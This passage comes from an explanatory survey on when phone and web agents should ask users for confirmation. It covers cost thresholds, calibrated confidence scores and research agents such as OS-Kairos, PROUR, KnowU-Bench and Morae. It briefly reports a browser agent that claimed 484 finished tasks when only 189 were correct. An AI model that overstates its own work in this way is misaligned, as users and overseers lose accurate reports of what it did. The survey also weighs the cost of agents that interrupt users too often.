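| Watching the agent | $0.10 | 0.33% | 0.67% | 50% |
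| Using another app | $0.44 | 1.5% | 2.9% | Never ask |
| Loses ten minutes | $6.00 | 20% | 40% | Never ask |

Asking about the sauce while the user is writing a message therefore wastes their time, however unsure the agent is. The threshold for asking about the order itself more than quadruples when the user is in another app, but an agent with a 5% chance of being wrong should still ask. At these values, combining two requests reduces their total cost from $0.88 to $0.54, because the user switches apps only once.

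The agent can also wait for a better moment. Tsubouchi and Okoshi (2017), in *People's Interruptibility in-the-wild*, describe a three-week trial in Yahoo Japan's Android app with 687,840 users. The app delayed notifications until the phone's sensors suggested a natural break, such as the user picking the phone up. The average delay was about four minutes, and the time users took to respond fell by almost half. *Investigating Episodes of Mobile Phone Activity* used a simpler signal and found that people dealt with notifications faster just after finishing a call or text than at random times. Neither result measures how much the interruption disrupted the user, but a quick response suggests that the moment was convenient.

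Some requests can wait longer than others. The dinner order would arrive at about 6:35, and the user wants it by seven, so the agent has roughly 25 minutes to spare at checkout, easily enough for a four-minute wait. The bank's security code may expire within minutes, so the agent should interrupt the user at once for that handover.

### Losses without a price and probabilities nobody knows

Some losses, such as the exposure of a medical record or a guest's allergic reaction, seem to have no dollar value. Horvitz allows for this by letting designers or users set the thresholds directly, as LookOut did. Such a threshold still implies a dollar value. If a question costs the user $0.10 and always catches the error, someone who chooses to be asked whenever the chance of error is above 1% is valuing the loss at $10. Calculating that value can expose a bad choice, such as using the same 1% threshold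 for a dipping sauce and a medical record.

The agent often needs only a rough estimate of the loss. If there is a 1% chance of error and asking would catch half of such errors, a question that costs ten cents is worth asking when the loss would be more than $20. A designer who can't put a price on a leaked medical record can still be confident that the leak is worse than losing $20.

Deciding whether to ask is harder when p is unknown, and the next section covers ways to estimate it. But even a wide range is often enough for a decision. Suppose the agent knows only that p, its chance of ordering the wrong dinner, is between 0.5% and 5%. If a wrong order loses $30, a question costs ten cents, and asking catches half the mistakes, then asking is worthwhile when p is above 0.67%, which falls inside that range. On average, asking loses 2.5 cents if p is 0.5% and saves 65 cents if p is 5%, so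 it is the safer choice unless the designer has good reason to think p is at the very bottom of the range.

The burden of being asked also varies between users, and no one knows it in advance. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues suggest calculating how heavily a user would have to weigh that burden to be equally happy with two policies. They tested eight AI models as customer-service agents with simulated users. Limiting the agents to between one and three questions per task lowered average task reward from 49.4 to 44.7 on a 100-point scale, and the burden on users' attention from 29.5 to 13.7 on a separate scale. A user who would give up more than about 0.3 points of reward to reduce the attention burden by one point should prefer the limit. These numbers come from text conversations and may not hold on a phone, but a designer could make the same comparison there.

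The formula also treats each decision separately. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) object in *When Should Users Check?* that this doesn't extend to long tasks, where one error can spoil every step after it. A later section covers their alternative. For a single step, the designer can include in L the damage to later steps.

### Rare disasters and mandatory confirmation

A one-in-100,000 chance of losing $10,000 costs ten cents on average. According to the formula, even a perfectly attentive user should be indifferent between facing that risk and answering a ten-second question. Many people would rather answer the question, because losing $10,000 could leave them unable to pay the rent, and the average loss doesn't reflect that.

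Very low error rates are also hard to verify. If an agent completes 1,000 test transfers without an error, the results are still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an error rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate the average loss would be $30 per transfer. No test of ordinary size could establish that the rate is as low as one in 100,000, so an agent that reports such a figure is relying on its own confidence, which no one can check.

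A sensible response is to require confirmation above a set loss, whatever the agent's estimate of p. The agent then asks if qpL is greater than c *or* if L is above the limit. The fixed minimum in the previous section works this way. Like insurance, it has the user accept a small, predictable loss to avoid a large, uncertain one. With a $50 limit, someone who makes 20 such purchases a month gives up about $2 worth of attention. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues likewise don't count mandatory confirmations toward the limit on questions, so an agent that has used up its questions on cuisine and spice levels must still ask before it pays.

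If users catch half of the mistakes they are asked to confirm, mandatory confirmation only halves the risk of a disaster, so the worst losses still call for a handover. Repeated requests lower the catch rate, as a later section discusses, so the limit for mandatory confirmation should be high enough to keep requests uncommon.

### Harm to people who never agreed

The calculation covers the user's losses, but an agent can also harm other people. If it posts a photo of the guests, they are the ones embarrassed. A designer can add their losses to L, which lowers the threshold and makes the agent ask more often. This helps if the user cares about the guests and notices the problem. A user who doesn't care may approve the post at once, so the catch rate could be lower for harm to others than for losses of the user's own money.

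Adding up the losses also raises a moral problem, because a small saving for the user can outweigh a serious harm to someone else if the harm is unlikely enough. Some limits should therefore hold regardless of the sums. *Proactive Service Agents* treats Horvitz's calculation as one case within a larger framework and separates permission from belief. Only a verified act of giving or withdrawing consent can change what the agent may do, so an agent that is 99.9% sure its user would agree to a payment still lacks permission to make it.

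Even a verified yes from the user doesn't establish that the guests consent, and a phone agent usually has no way to ask them. Mandatory confirmation works less well here than for rare disasters, because the user may have no right to decide for the guests. The agent should still hand the photo over to the user, who should ask the guests before posting it.

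## Estimating how likely the agent is to be wrong

An agent can estimate p, the chance that its intended action is wrong, by attaching a confidence score to each action. A score of 93% puts p at 7%, so an agent with an asking threshold of 5% would ask.

### Why the score must be calibrated

Suppose picking the wrong side dish costs the user $1, a question costs $0.10, and the user catches every mistake. The asking threshold is then 10%, so the agent should act alone when its confidence is above 90%. The table shows three imaginary agents that each make 100 such choices.

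| Agent | Confidence | Correct choices | What it does | Cost to the user | Cost of doing the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 95% | 95 | Acts alone | $5 | $10 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 75 | Acts alone | $25 | $10 |
| Underconfident | 80% | 98 | Asks every time | $10 | $2 |

An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it succeeds. An overconfident agent acts when it should ask, which might cost its user an extra $15, for example. An underconfident agent asks too often, such as asking 100 questions to prevent two $1 mistakes.

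A designer can correct a consistent bias by running the agent on test tasks and counting its mistakes. If choices with a score of 95% are right 75% of the time, the software can treat 95% as 75%. This correction is harder for scores near 100%. In the dinner order example, where a mistake would lose the user $30, the threshold for asking was a 0.67% chance of error with a user who catches half the mistakes. The designer would need to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, which takes about 2,000 test orders.

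Calibrated scores don't always show which steps to ask about. An agent that is right 80% of the time and gives every step a score of 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish one step from another. AUROC measures how well scores separate successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

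### Ways to get a score

The simplest method is to have the model rate its confidence as a number. Software can also look at the probabilities the model assigned to its own output, run the model several times to see whether it taps the same place, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activity. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026) proposes a score for taps that accounts for each digit's place in the coordinates, since an error in the hundreds digit could move a tap to a different button, while an error in the last digit hardly matters. The paper recommends using the score to trigger clarification or human review, and warns against treating it as proof that an agent is safe to deploy.

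The best method depends on the model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods on four open models that had to find the right place to click in a screenshot. Only eight of the methods could be tested on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because outsiders can't inspect those models' internal activity. Methods that use internal activity were the most consistent on the open models, but none was best everywhere. The methods' ranking on the open models also barely predicted their ranking on the commercial ones, with an average correlation of 0.08. The tests used single clicks, mostly on desktop screens, but designers of phone agents should expect the same problem and test any method on the model their agent will use.

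On one set of screenshots, Gemini's stated confidence separated good clicks from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.97. But nearly all its scores were either 0 or 1, so a designer couldn't use them to set a stricter threshold for making a payment than for choosing a dipping sauce.

Kumar and colleagues also turned scores into circles on the screen, sized to contain the center of the correct target with a chosen probability. A phone agent could ask before tapping when the circle contains "Place order" as well as the intended button. A well-calibrated score could make the circles 40% to 60% smaller. But the circles could miss the target more often than intended when the interface differed from the one used for calibration.

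### Training an agent to score its own actions

Cheng and colleagues built OS-Kairos by training an existing phone agent, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, to produce a score with every action. To get examples, they ran the agent on real phones with GPT-4o as a critic. They collected 1,000 instructions in English and Chinese, and each step went as follows:

1. The agent proposed an action.
2. GPT-4o, working from the screenshot, a list of the text and icons on it, and a plan for the task, proposed its own action.
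3. GPT-4o graded the agent's action from 1, meaning that it definitely could not achieve the goal, to 5, meaning that it definitely would. If the two actions were of different types, such as a tap and a scroll, the grade could be at most 3.
4. The phone carried out the agent's action if the grade was 5 and GPT-4o's action otherwise, so that one mistake didn't end the run.

In one shopping task, the agent proposed scrolling when it needed to tap the filter button, so GPT-4o's tap replaced the scroll.

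The researchers checked and corrected the recordings, then trained the agent to output the action and the score as a single sequence. The score comes last, so the model predicts it after choosing the action. In most of their tests, the agent called for help when the score was below 4.

These scores are grades, not probabilities, and they measure agreement with GPT-4o. If both models misread a screen in the same way, the mistake gets a 5. A designer must therefore measure how often actions with each score fail before using the scores in the asking formula.

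In the published results, the critic graded 96.4% of the steps that OS-Kairos carried out alone as safe to do alone. It should have asked on the other 3.6%. As a rough estimate of the error rate, that would be fine for the dipping sauce but is far above the 0.67% threshold for the $30 order, so the agent should ask before paying even when its score is high. Cheng and colleagues used the same threshold for every step, but a designer could set a different one for each level of loss.

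### Who gave the "human" help

OS-Kairos completed 88.2% of its test tasks, compared with 14.3% for the agent it was built from. But whenever OS-Kairos asked for help in this test, software rather than a person supplied the correct action from the recording. An agent that asked at every step would have scored 100%. The 88.2% therefore shows how well OS-Kairos asked for help when it would otherwise have made a mistake, given a helper who answers instantly and is never wrong.

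In the earlier pilot, GPT-4o helped at every step and made mistakes of its own. The rise from the pilot's 62% to 88.2% doesn't show that selective asking works better than constant asking, because the answers also got better.

Cheng and colleagues did use a human helper in a smaller test of 50 instructions on real phones. OS-Kairos completed 70% of the tasks when a person helped and 32% when GPT-4o helped, while the original agent completed 26% alone. The benefit of asking therefore depended heavily on whether the helper knew the answer.

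When the score was low, the person supplied the next action, which is closer to a handover than to answering a confirmation request. A user who only tapped "No" would have left the agent to find another route. OS-Kairos also doesn't explain what it is unsure about, unlike the agents in the next section, which are trained to put their questions in words.

### Correcting scores that are too low

About 29% of OS-Kairos's requests came at steps it could have done correctly alone, according to the critic's grades. In *Mobile-Aptus*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attribute these unnecessary requests to the low scores OS-Kairos gives correct actions. Their agent, also called Mobile-Aptus, gets the same training as OS-Kairos, followed by a second stage to correct its scores.

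The researchers run the trained agent on its training examples and pick out the steps where its score falls on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose the agent correctly closes a discount pop-up but gives the action a 2 when the critic gave it a 5. The software finds the training steps with the most similar text and screenshots. For each one, it pairs a *chosen* answer, which has the recorded action and its correct score, with a *rejected* answer, which has the agent's own action and a wrong score. If the agent scored the similar step correctly, the software gives the rejected answer a made-up score as far as possible from the correct one.

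The agent then learns from these pairs through direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model to favor one answer over another. For each pair, training reduces

−log σ(β[r(chosen) − r(rejected)]), where r(y) = log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

Here x is the input, including the screen and the instruction, π(y | x) is the probability the model now gives answer y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The quantity falls when the chosen answer becomes more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than before this stage. If both answers contain the same action, only a change in the score can reduce it.

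The table compares the two agents. The test-set figures use recorded correct actions as help, and the real-phone figures use a person.

| | OS-Kairos | Mobile-Aptus |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that were needed, test set | 71% | 85% |
| Requests per task, test set | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Steps correct, test set | 95.9% | 88.6% |
| Tasks completed, test set | 88.2% | 68.3% |
| Requests per task, real phones | 0.96 | 0.64 |
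| Tasks completed, real phones | 70% | 62% |

Wu and colleagues report that Mobile-Aptus completed 62% of tasks on real phones, 26 percentage points more than the baseline, GPT-4o. But GPT-4o worked alone, while Mobile-Aptus could ask a person for help. Compared with OS-Kairos, which had the same kind of help, Mobile-Aptus asked a third less often and completed four fewer of the 50 tasks, though a four-task difference could be due to chance.

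The difference on the test set is much larger. Mobile-Aptus made about half a request fewer per task, but its success rate was 20 percentage points lower. If each request costs the user ten cents, this is worthwhile only if a failed task costs less than about 27 cents. If each request takes ten minutes of the user's time, worth $6, the break-even point rises to about $16. Wu and colleagues reply, correctly, that task success alone is a poor measure, because an agent could reach 100% by asking at every step. But a fair comparison would set both agents' thresholds so that they ask equally often.

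Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much the scores improved and how much the agent just became more willing to act. The share of steps on which the agent correctly decided whether to ask rose from 86.9% to 88.6% on the main test set. Of three other sets, it rose by 0.3 points on one, stayed the same on another and fell by 2 points on the third. The second stage clearly reduces requests, but the evidence that it makes the scores more accurate is weaker.

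Both agents asked far more often on unfamiliar tasks. On AITZ, a set of phone tasks that neither had trained on, OS-Kairos made 6.4 requests per task and Mobile-Aptus made 5.2, although the tasks average only about seven steps. Many of these requests were probably justified, since the original agent got only 34% of AITZ steps right. Still, if a delivery app had just changed its layout, such an agent might ask its user for help at almost every screen.

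An agent can avoid interrupting the user by asking another model for help first. On the test set, the original agent alone succeeded at 14% of tasks. Mobile-Aptus succeeded at 47% when a team of GPT-4o agents answered its requests for help, and at 68% when the help was always correct. Using the GPT-4o agents added about half a second on average. However, asking another model can mean sending screenshots of private apps to another company's servers.

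### What a higher threshold gives up

*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a phone agent acts only on its more confident predictions. The agent uses recent activity to guess what the user will want to do next, then offers to do it. Before each offer, a model rates the guess from 0 to 1 on how well it fits the user's needs and whether the agent has enough detail to carry it out. The agent drops any guess rated below a set threshold.

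The first three columns of the table give their results, and the last two follow from them.

| Threshold | Predictions acted on | Success among those | Successes per 100 predictions | Failures per 100 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 22.7% | 22.7 | 77.3 |
| 0.60 | 40% | 29.4% | 11.8 | 28.2 |
| 0.80 | 14% | 34.6% | 4.8 | 9.2 |

A threshold of 0.60 prevents 49 failures but loses 11 successes, which is worthwhile if a failure harms the user more than about 22% as much as a success helps. Raising the threshold to 0.80 prevents another 19 failures and loses 7 more successes. This increase prevents fewer failures per success lost, so it is worthwhile only if a failure harms the user at least 36% as much as a success helps.

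The ratings only weakly separate good guesses from bad ones. About 18% of the guesses that the 0.60 threshold dropped would have succeeded, compared with 29% of those it kept. Almost two-thirds of the guesses rated 0.80 or higher still failed. This is partly because the rating comes before the agent opens any app, so it can't reflect the screens the agent will encounter. When Yan and colleagues gave the agent the user's true intention, it still completed only 47.6% of the tasks.

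Nobody had requested these suggestions, so the agent could drop one with little harm. An agent told to order dinner would have to ask the user instead of dropping the task. With a threshold of 0.80 and scores like these, it would ask 86 times out of 100.

### Predicting whether the whole task will fail

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that even perfectly calibrated scores for single steps don't reveal the chance that a whole task will succeed. The earlier figure of 57% for eleven steps that are each 95% reliable assumes that mistakes are independent. With equally well calibrated step scores, the success rate would be 95% if all the mistakes fell in the same 5% of runs, but only 45% if no run contained more than one mistake.

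Lin and colleagues found that mistakes within real runs tend to be linked, so multiplying the step scores gives the wrong estimate for the whole run. In their experiments with four models, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict outcomes better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence late in the runs.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested how early in a run confidence can predict failure in web research agents, which search for the answer to a hard question over dozens of steps. They followed five open models on three sets of questions. At the halfway point, none of the measures they tried had an average AUROC above 0.60. When the agent had finished, its stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85.

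This is probably because the agents kept changing direction. On one set of questions, they did so at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. Low confidence in a search that the agent is about to abandon has little to do with whether it eventually finds the answer. Confidence was much more informative after the last change of direction, for both easy and hard questions.

The agents were also overconfident. Their average confidence halfway through a run was 77%, but only 31% of runs succeeded. In the main prompt, Li and colleagues asked how likely the current step was to produce useful information, so some of this gap may come from comparing that estimate with the success of the whole task. But when they asked one of the models about the final answer instead, its early confidence still predicted failure poorly.

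The experiment then compared two ways of using the confidence scores. In one, the agent stopped to rethink whenever its confidence fell below 80% during the task. In the other, it finished the task and, if its final confidence was below 90%, started again with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong. Starting again gave more accurate answers for a similar number of steps, with both models tested and on all three sets of questions. Neither method involved a person, so the experiment doesn't show that asking a user midway would be useless. A user can give the agent information it couldn't get by rethinking, such as that the guests want Thai food.

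### Orders that can't be restarted

A research agent can throw away a bad answer and search again, but a phone agent that has already paid for dinner may have to buy a second one if it starts over.

Li and colleagues suspected that early confidence would be more informative when actions have lasting effects, so they also tested three of the models on 89 command-line tasks, in which an agent creates and changes files. At the halfway point, AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.78, and the agents changed direction less often. This supports their explanation, although coding and web research differ in many other ways. Li and colleagues did not test shopping, and a phone agent's scores may not behave like a coding agent's.

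Most of the dinner errand resembles research more than coding, because the agent can leave a restaurant's menu or empty the cart without consequence. Most of the lasting effects come from a few steps, such as accepting the free trial and placing the order. A designer can therefore apply the finding about restarts by treating the checkout page as the end of the task, since the agent has made all its choices by then but hasn't spent any money. If the agent isn't confident in the finished cart, it can start again or ask the user what to change.

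An agent should ask the user to confirm a payment even when its confidence is high. In experiments, agents' final confidence was the best signal of whether their answers were wrong, but a substantial share of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were still wrong.

Early in a task, a separate monitor may detect trouble better than the agent's own confidence score. Li and colleagues had a second model monitor one research agent for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the monitor's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's stated confidence, but by the end the agent's confidence was the better predictor. On a phone, such a monitor could detect when the agent keeps reopening the same menu and prompt it to ask the user for help.

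## Deciding what to ask when the instruction is incomplete

A low confidence score shows that an agent may be wrong, but not what information it is missing. When the agent has low confidence at the search bar in step 4 of the dinner errand, it is missing what the guests like and has to ask the user. If it has low confidence about the $9 of fees in the cart, it can find out what they are for without asking, by tapping the line.

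### Preferences, facts and permission

An agent that isn't ready to act may lack a preference, a fact or permission.

A *preference* is a choice that is up to the user, such as whether to order Thai food or pizza. The agent can ask about it or infer it from the user's past choices.

If the instruction is missing a *fact* about the app or the world, such as whether a restaurant can deliver by seven, the agent should look it up. If the agent asked instead, the user would have to open the app to answer, which is the work they wanted to avoid.

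An agent can know what the user wants and every relevant fact but still lack the *authority* to act. It then needs to ask the user to confirm, unless the user gave permission in advance.

One step can involve a fact, a preference and a permission. When an agent orders dinner, the user's home address is a fact stored in the delivery app. Whether dinner should go to the home or the office is a preference, and sending it there at the user's expense requires permission. An agent that confuses these asks bad questions. It might ask "What is your address?" and make the user type something the app already has. Or it might ask only "Place this order?" and not learn about a guest's peanut allergy unless the user happens to think of it.

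### Asking the user or checking the app

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, call the choice between asking the user and looking something up *uncertainty routing*. They studied text-based customer-service agents for a shop and an airline, which talk to a simulated customer and look up information by calling functions. Across 19,022 decisions that involved some uncertainty, 89.1% of the missing information was about the world and 10.9% was about what the customer wanted. The largest group, 6,438 cases, involved finding the right record, such as the customer's ID. In 645 cases, the agent asked the customer for something it could have looked up.

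The split is probably different on phones. A customer-service agent starts without the customer's identity, while a phone agent usually works in apps where the user has already signed in. A short instruction such as "order dinner" also leaves open more choices that depend on the user's taste than a request to cancel a flight does.

Their system, PROUR, decides where to look by testing whether different readings of the request lead to different actions:

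1. A model makes five separate guesses at what the user wants.
2. For each guess, it proposes four next actions, and the software pools all the valid ones in one list.
3. The model rates how likely each action on the list is under each guess.

Let pₖ be the resulting probabilities under guess k, and p̄ their average over the five guesses. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, is zero when one action is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more actions. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

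H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − average H(pₖ)] + average H(pₖ)

The part in brackets measures how much the guesses differ on what to do. If it is above a threshold, the agent asks the user. The last term measures the doubt that would remain even if the agent knew what the user wanted. If only the last term is high, the agent looks up more information, and if both are low, it acts. PROUR first checks whether to ask the user because the user's answer may change what the agent should look up.

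Suppose the only two guesses are that the guests want Thai food or pizza. Under each guess, the agent is certain what to type, so the last term is zero. The average is split evenly between "Thai" and "pizza", so its entropy is 0.69 with natural logarithms. All of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the guesses, so the agent should ask. If the agent is instead split evenly between the same two restaurants under both guesses because it can't tell which one is open, the bracket is zero and the last term is 0.69, so it should check the opening hours.

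With a small model as the agent, PROUR completed 28.2% of tasks, compared with 17.4% for the same agent without it. A version that could only ask the user completed 25.2%, and one that could only check the world completed 22.9%. PROUR also needed 21 steps, compared with 29 for the plain agent. With a stronger model, adding PROUR raised the success rate from 37.1% to 48.2%.

Li and colleagues exclude required confirmations from the routing. If the company's policy requires the customer's consent, the agent requests it as an ordinary action, even when it is certain. This supports treating a lack of authority as a separate gap, since better information can't fill it.

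PROUR would be hard to move to a phone as it stands, because it makes about 30 model calls per decision and its checking step can use only functions that read data without changing it. A phone has no such read-only mode, so if a "Continue" button might charge the user's card, the agent needs permission before tapping it.

Li and colleagues also trained a small model to write the questions. When the question is for the user, the reward is

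log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)

averaged over the words of the goal. A question earns more the more its answer helps the model identify what the user really wants. But the reward doesn't subtract the cost of interrupting anyone, or take account of how much a wrong guess would matter. A question about dipping sauce could earn as much as one about allergies, so a designer would still need the earlier calculation to decide which questions are worth asking.

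### Vague instructions and hidden preferences

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, April 2026) tests how well phone agents fill in missing preferences. It runs on an emulated Android phone with 23 apps, two of them for food delivery. It has 42 general tasks with complete instructions, 86 personalized tasks with vague instructions, such as ordering a light lunch on a reasonable budget, and 64 proactive tasks. In a proactive task, the agent gets no request and must decide from the time, the place and the state of the phone whether to act, make an offer or stay silent.

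The tasks involve four invented users: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. Each has a profile, hidden from the agent, that lists their diet, favorite apps, habits and priorities. The agent instead gets a log of the user's past activity, mixed with irrelevant entries. One entry in the researcher's log, for example, records an order of Kung Pao chicken with a request for no peanuts. The agent can also ask questions, which GPT-4o answers as the user, based on the hidden profile. A later section covers the weaknesses of this setup.

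The table shows the success rates of the three best of the 11 models, with easy and hard tasks combined.

| Model | General | Personalized | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 44% | 69% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 79% | 30% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 79% | 28% | 44% |

Chen and colleagues report that even leading models score below 50% when they have to infer preferences or judge when to step in. Sonnet 4.6 scored below 50% only on the personalized tasks. It completed 84% of the easy proactive tasks and 53% of the hard ones. Newer Claude and Gemini models have since been released, so these scores describe the models of early 2026, not current ones.

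The researchers also sorted Sonnet 4.6's failures by hand. Their percentages for the personalized tasks correspond to 48 failures. In 32 of them, the agent hadn't asked for something it needed to know, and in 13 it had satisfied only some of the user's preferences. Together these make up 93.8% of the failures. Only two failures came from trouble operating the apps, and one from getting the main preference wrong.

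In one clarification failure, the user asked the agent to remove the clothes they didn't like from their shopping cart. The log had too little information about the user's taste in clothes, but the agent kept browsing the cart instead of asking. In a partial failure, the agent understood that it should remove clothes that were too expensive, but it used the wrong shopping app.

The benchmark counts a task as completed only if the agent scores above 0.99 out of 1, and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.79 on the personalized tasks. A user might accept some of the lunch orders that the benchmark counts as failures, but an order with the right restaurant, price and drink could be worse than no lunch if it includes peanuts and the user is allergic to them.

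Asking more questions didn't guarantee better results. Sonnet 4.6 asked an average of 0.4 questions per personalized task, while Seed 2.0 Pro asked roughly twice as many and completed fewer tasks. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that asking more would have hurt Sonnet 4.6. Its 32 clarification failures suggest it would have done better by asking more, provided it asked about the right things.

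The best way to give an agent the user's history is also unclear. Chen and colleagues tested three small models with either the full log or only the entries that a search picked out as relevant. One did better with the search, one did better with the full log, and the third showed no consistent pattern. All three scored slightly higher when the full log contained irrelevant entries than when it didn't. Irrelevant entries are unlikely to help, so differences of a few points in this test may well be due to chance.

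### Training a model to ask

A designer can prompt a model to ask when something is unclear, or train it on examples of when to ask. *InquireMobile* (Ai, Bu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on such examples. The model is so small that it rarely asked anything useful before training.

To find situations that call for a question, the researchers had people explore apps on real phones, which produced about 80,000 screenshots. Annotators picked out 975 where an agent would need the user and wrote a task for each. More than half involved unclear intentions, and others involved logins, permissions, payments or deletions. GPT-4o drafted a question and a reason for asking it, and the annotators corrected both. The researchers added 3,000 ordinary examples so that the model would also learn when to act without asking.

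In the first stage of training, the model learned to imitate the annotated answers. In the second, it produced four answers for each example, and a program scored each one on its format, its type of action (such as asking instead of tapping), and its details. For the details, a tap had to land on the right element, and a question had to resemble the annotators' wording. Training then raised the probability of answers that scored above the average of the four.

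The test, InquireBench, used 190 instructions, half in Chinese and half in English, on two phones and an emulator. To create obstacles for the agent, the researchers logged some apps out, hid others in folders and turned off location access for the maps. GPT-4o judged the results.

| Agent | Asked correctly | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| GUI-R1-3B, the best baseline at asking | 5.8% | 4.8% |
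| First stage only | 27.9% | 2.2% |
| Second stage only | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Both stages | 52.6% | 7.9% |

Ai and colleagues report a gain of 46.8 percentage points (52.6% versus 5.8%), measured against baselines that are all small or specialized agents. They also ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a larger Qwen model, but reported only their task success, which was at most 6.3%. The test therefore doesn't show that InquireMobile is better at asking than a large general model.

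Both stages seem necessary. After imitation alone, the model asked for confirmation even when the user wanted it to go ahead, and it completed fewer tasks than before training. The second stage alone hardly taught it to ask, probably because a model that almost never asks has few chances to be rewarded for asking.

Every InquireBench instruction requires the agent to ask a question, so the main score doesn't measure how often it would ask unnecessary ones. The researchers recruited about 200 people in stations, schools and shopping malls, who rated the fully trained agent 2.25 out of 5. This was the highest rating of any agent they saw, but it was still poor, which is understandable given that the agent failed more than nine in ten tasks.

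*VeriOS* adds more structure to the decision by having the agent classify the situation before it acts or asks. The agent must ask when several options fit, information is missing, the action is sensitive, or something has gone wrong on the screen. The researchers split each training example in two. In one half, the model sees the screen and learns to classify the situation and write a question. In the other, it also sees the question and the user's answer, and learns to pick the action. The model trains on both halves of one example before moving to the next. A further stage then rewards correct classifications, questions and actions.

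The researchers collected 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, computers and websites. About 60% show situations where the agent should ask the user a question. They compared the agent with 13 others, including GPT-4o. The table shows the share of steps each agent got right.

| Situation | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best baseline | VeriOS-Agent-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Several options fit | 17% | 48% |
| Information is missing | 21% | 73% |
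| Something has gone wrong | 50% | 84% |
| The action is sensitive | 78% | 94% |
| Normal | 72% | 70% |
| All | 54% | 74% |

The overall score for VeriOS-Agent looks a little high. The category scores average about 70% when weighted by the number of test screens of each type, as implied by the percentages in the results. The larger problem with the comparison is that VeriOS-Agent could ask the user and get an answer, while the baselines seem to have worked without one. If a screen shows three suitable restaurants, an agent without the answer can only guess. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the answers rather than from better judgment about when to ask.

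Classification accuracy tests that judgment more directly. Existing agents classified the situation correctly on 47% to 61% of screens, and a smaller version of VeriOS-Agent did so on 80%. Some of the errors may be harmless, since an agent that mistakes missing information for a choice between options will still ask the user.

Both projects teach the agent to ask about pop-ups. In an example from *VeriOS*, the user answers by telling the agent to click "CLOSE". Most pop-ups don't involve a preference or need the user's permission, and the agent can close the discount offer at step 2 of the dinner errand without help. A model trained on such examples will learn to ask unnecessary questions. A designer who reuses this data should first sort it by what information the agent lacks, and keep the questions that only the user can answer.

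### Pausing when several options fit

An agent can also complete a task exactly as instructed and still make a choice the user would have wanted to make. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which four blind and low-vision people used a web-browser agent for a week. The agent reported finishing 484 tasks but had completed only 189 correctly. It made a mistake in 113 of the others. In the remaining 182, it made a choice that belonged to the user, because the request left something out or several options fit it equally well.

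One participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water. Several flavors tied for the lowest price, and the agent put one in the cart without mentioning the others. In interviews, participants said that in 95% of such cases they hadn't realized there was a choice. Sighted people can see the alternatives if they are watching the screen, but not if the agent is working in the background.

Morae, the agent that Peng and colleagues built in response, checks at every step whether to pause:

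1. It plans its next actions and marks those that are critical, because they carry out something the user specified or reveal details the user would need. Sorting the drinks by price is critical, since the agent can't see the tie until it has done so.
2. It writes questions to itself, such as whether several products match the request or whether the request leaves out a necessary detail. It answers each with "yes", "no", "can't tell" or "not important". A single "yes" means there is a choice to make.
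3. It checks whether it has collected enough information, such as flavors and ratings, for the user to choose.

In Morae's method, the agent first finishes any critical actions. If there is no choice to make, it continues. If there is one, it gathers any information it lacks, then pauses and asks the user. In the dinner errand, it would find the restaurants that can deliver by seven before asking the user to pick one.

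Peng and colleagues tested this on 256 web tasks, half of which called for a pause. To succeed, an agent had to pause at exactly the right step in those tasks and finish the others without pausing. They ran each task three times.

| | Simple instruction to pause | Checks without planning | OpenAI Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success when a pause was needed | 18% | 41% | 51% | 66% |
| Success when no pause was needed | 33% | 28% | 56% | 45% |
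| Share of pauses that were correct | 60% | 33% | 59% | 60% |
| Share of needed pauses it made | 19% | 58% | 59% | 70% |

An agent told only to pause when a preference was unclear missed four out of five necessary pauses. When it checked at every step, it found many more, but without the planning in step 1, two-thirds of its pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong time. Morae did better than Operator, OpenAI's browser agent at the time, on tasks that called for a pause, and worse on the rest. Overall, Morae scored 55% and Operator 53%. In everyday use, fewer than half of a person's tasks may call for a pause, so more of Morae's pauses would be unnecessary.

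In a separate study, ten blind and low-vision people tried nine tasks on three websites with Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, the agent that Morae extends. All ten preferred Morae. They completed 5.5 tasks on average with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with TaxyAI. With Morae, they also made more choices that matched their preferences, averaging 4.0, compared with 3.0 with Operator and 1.9 with TaxyAI.

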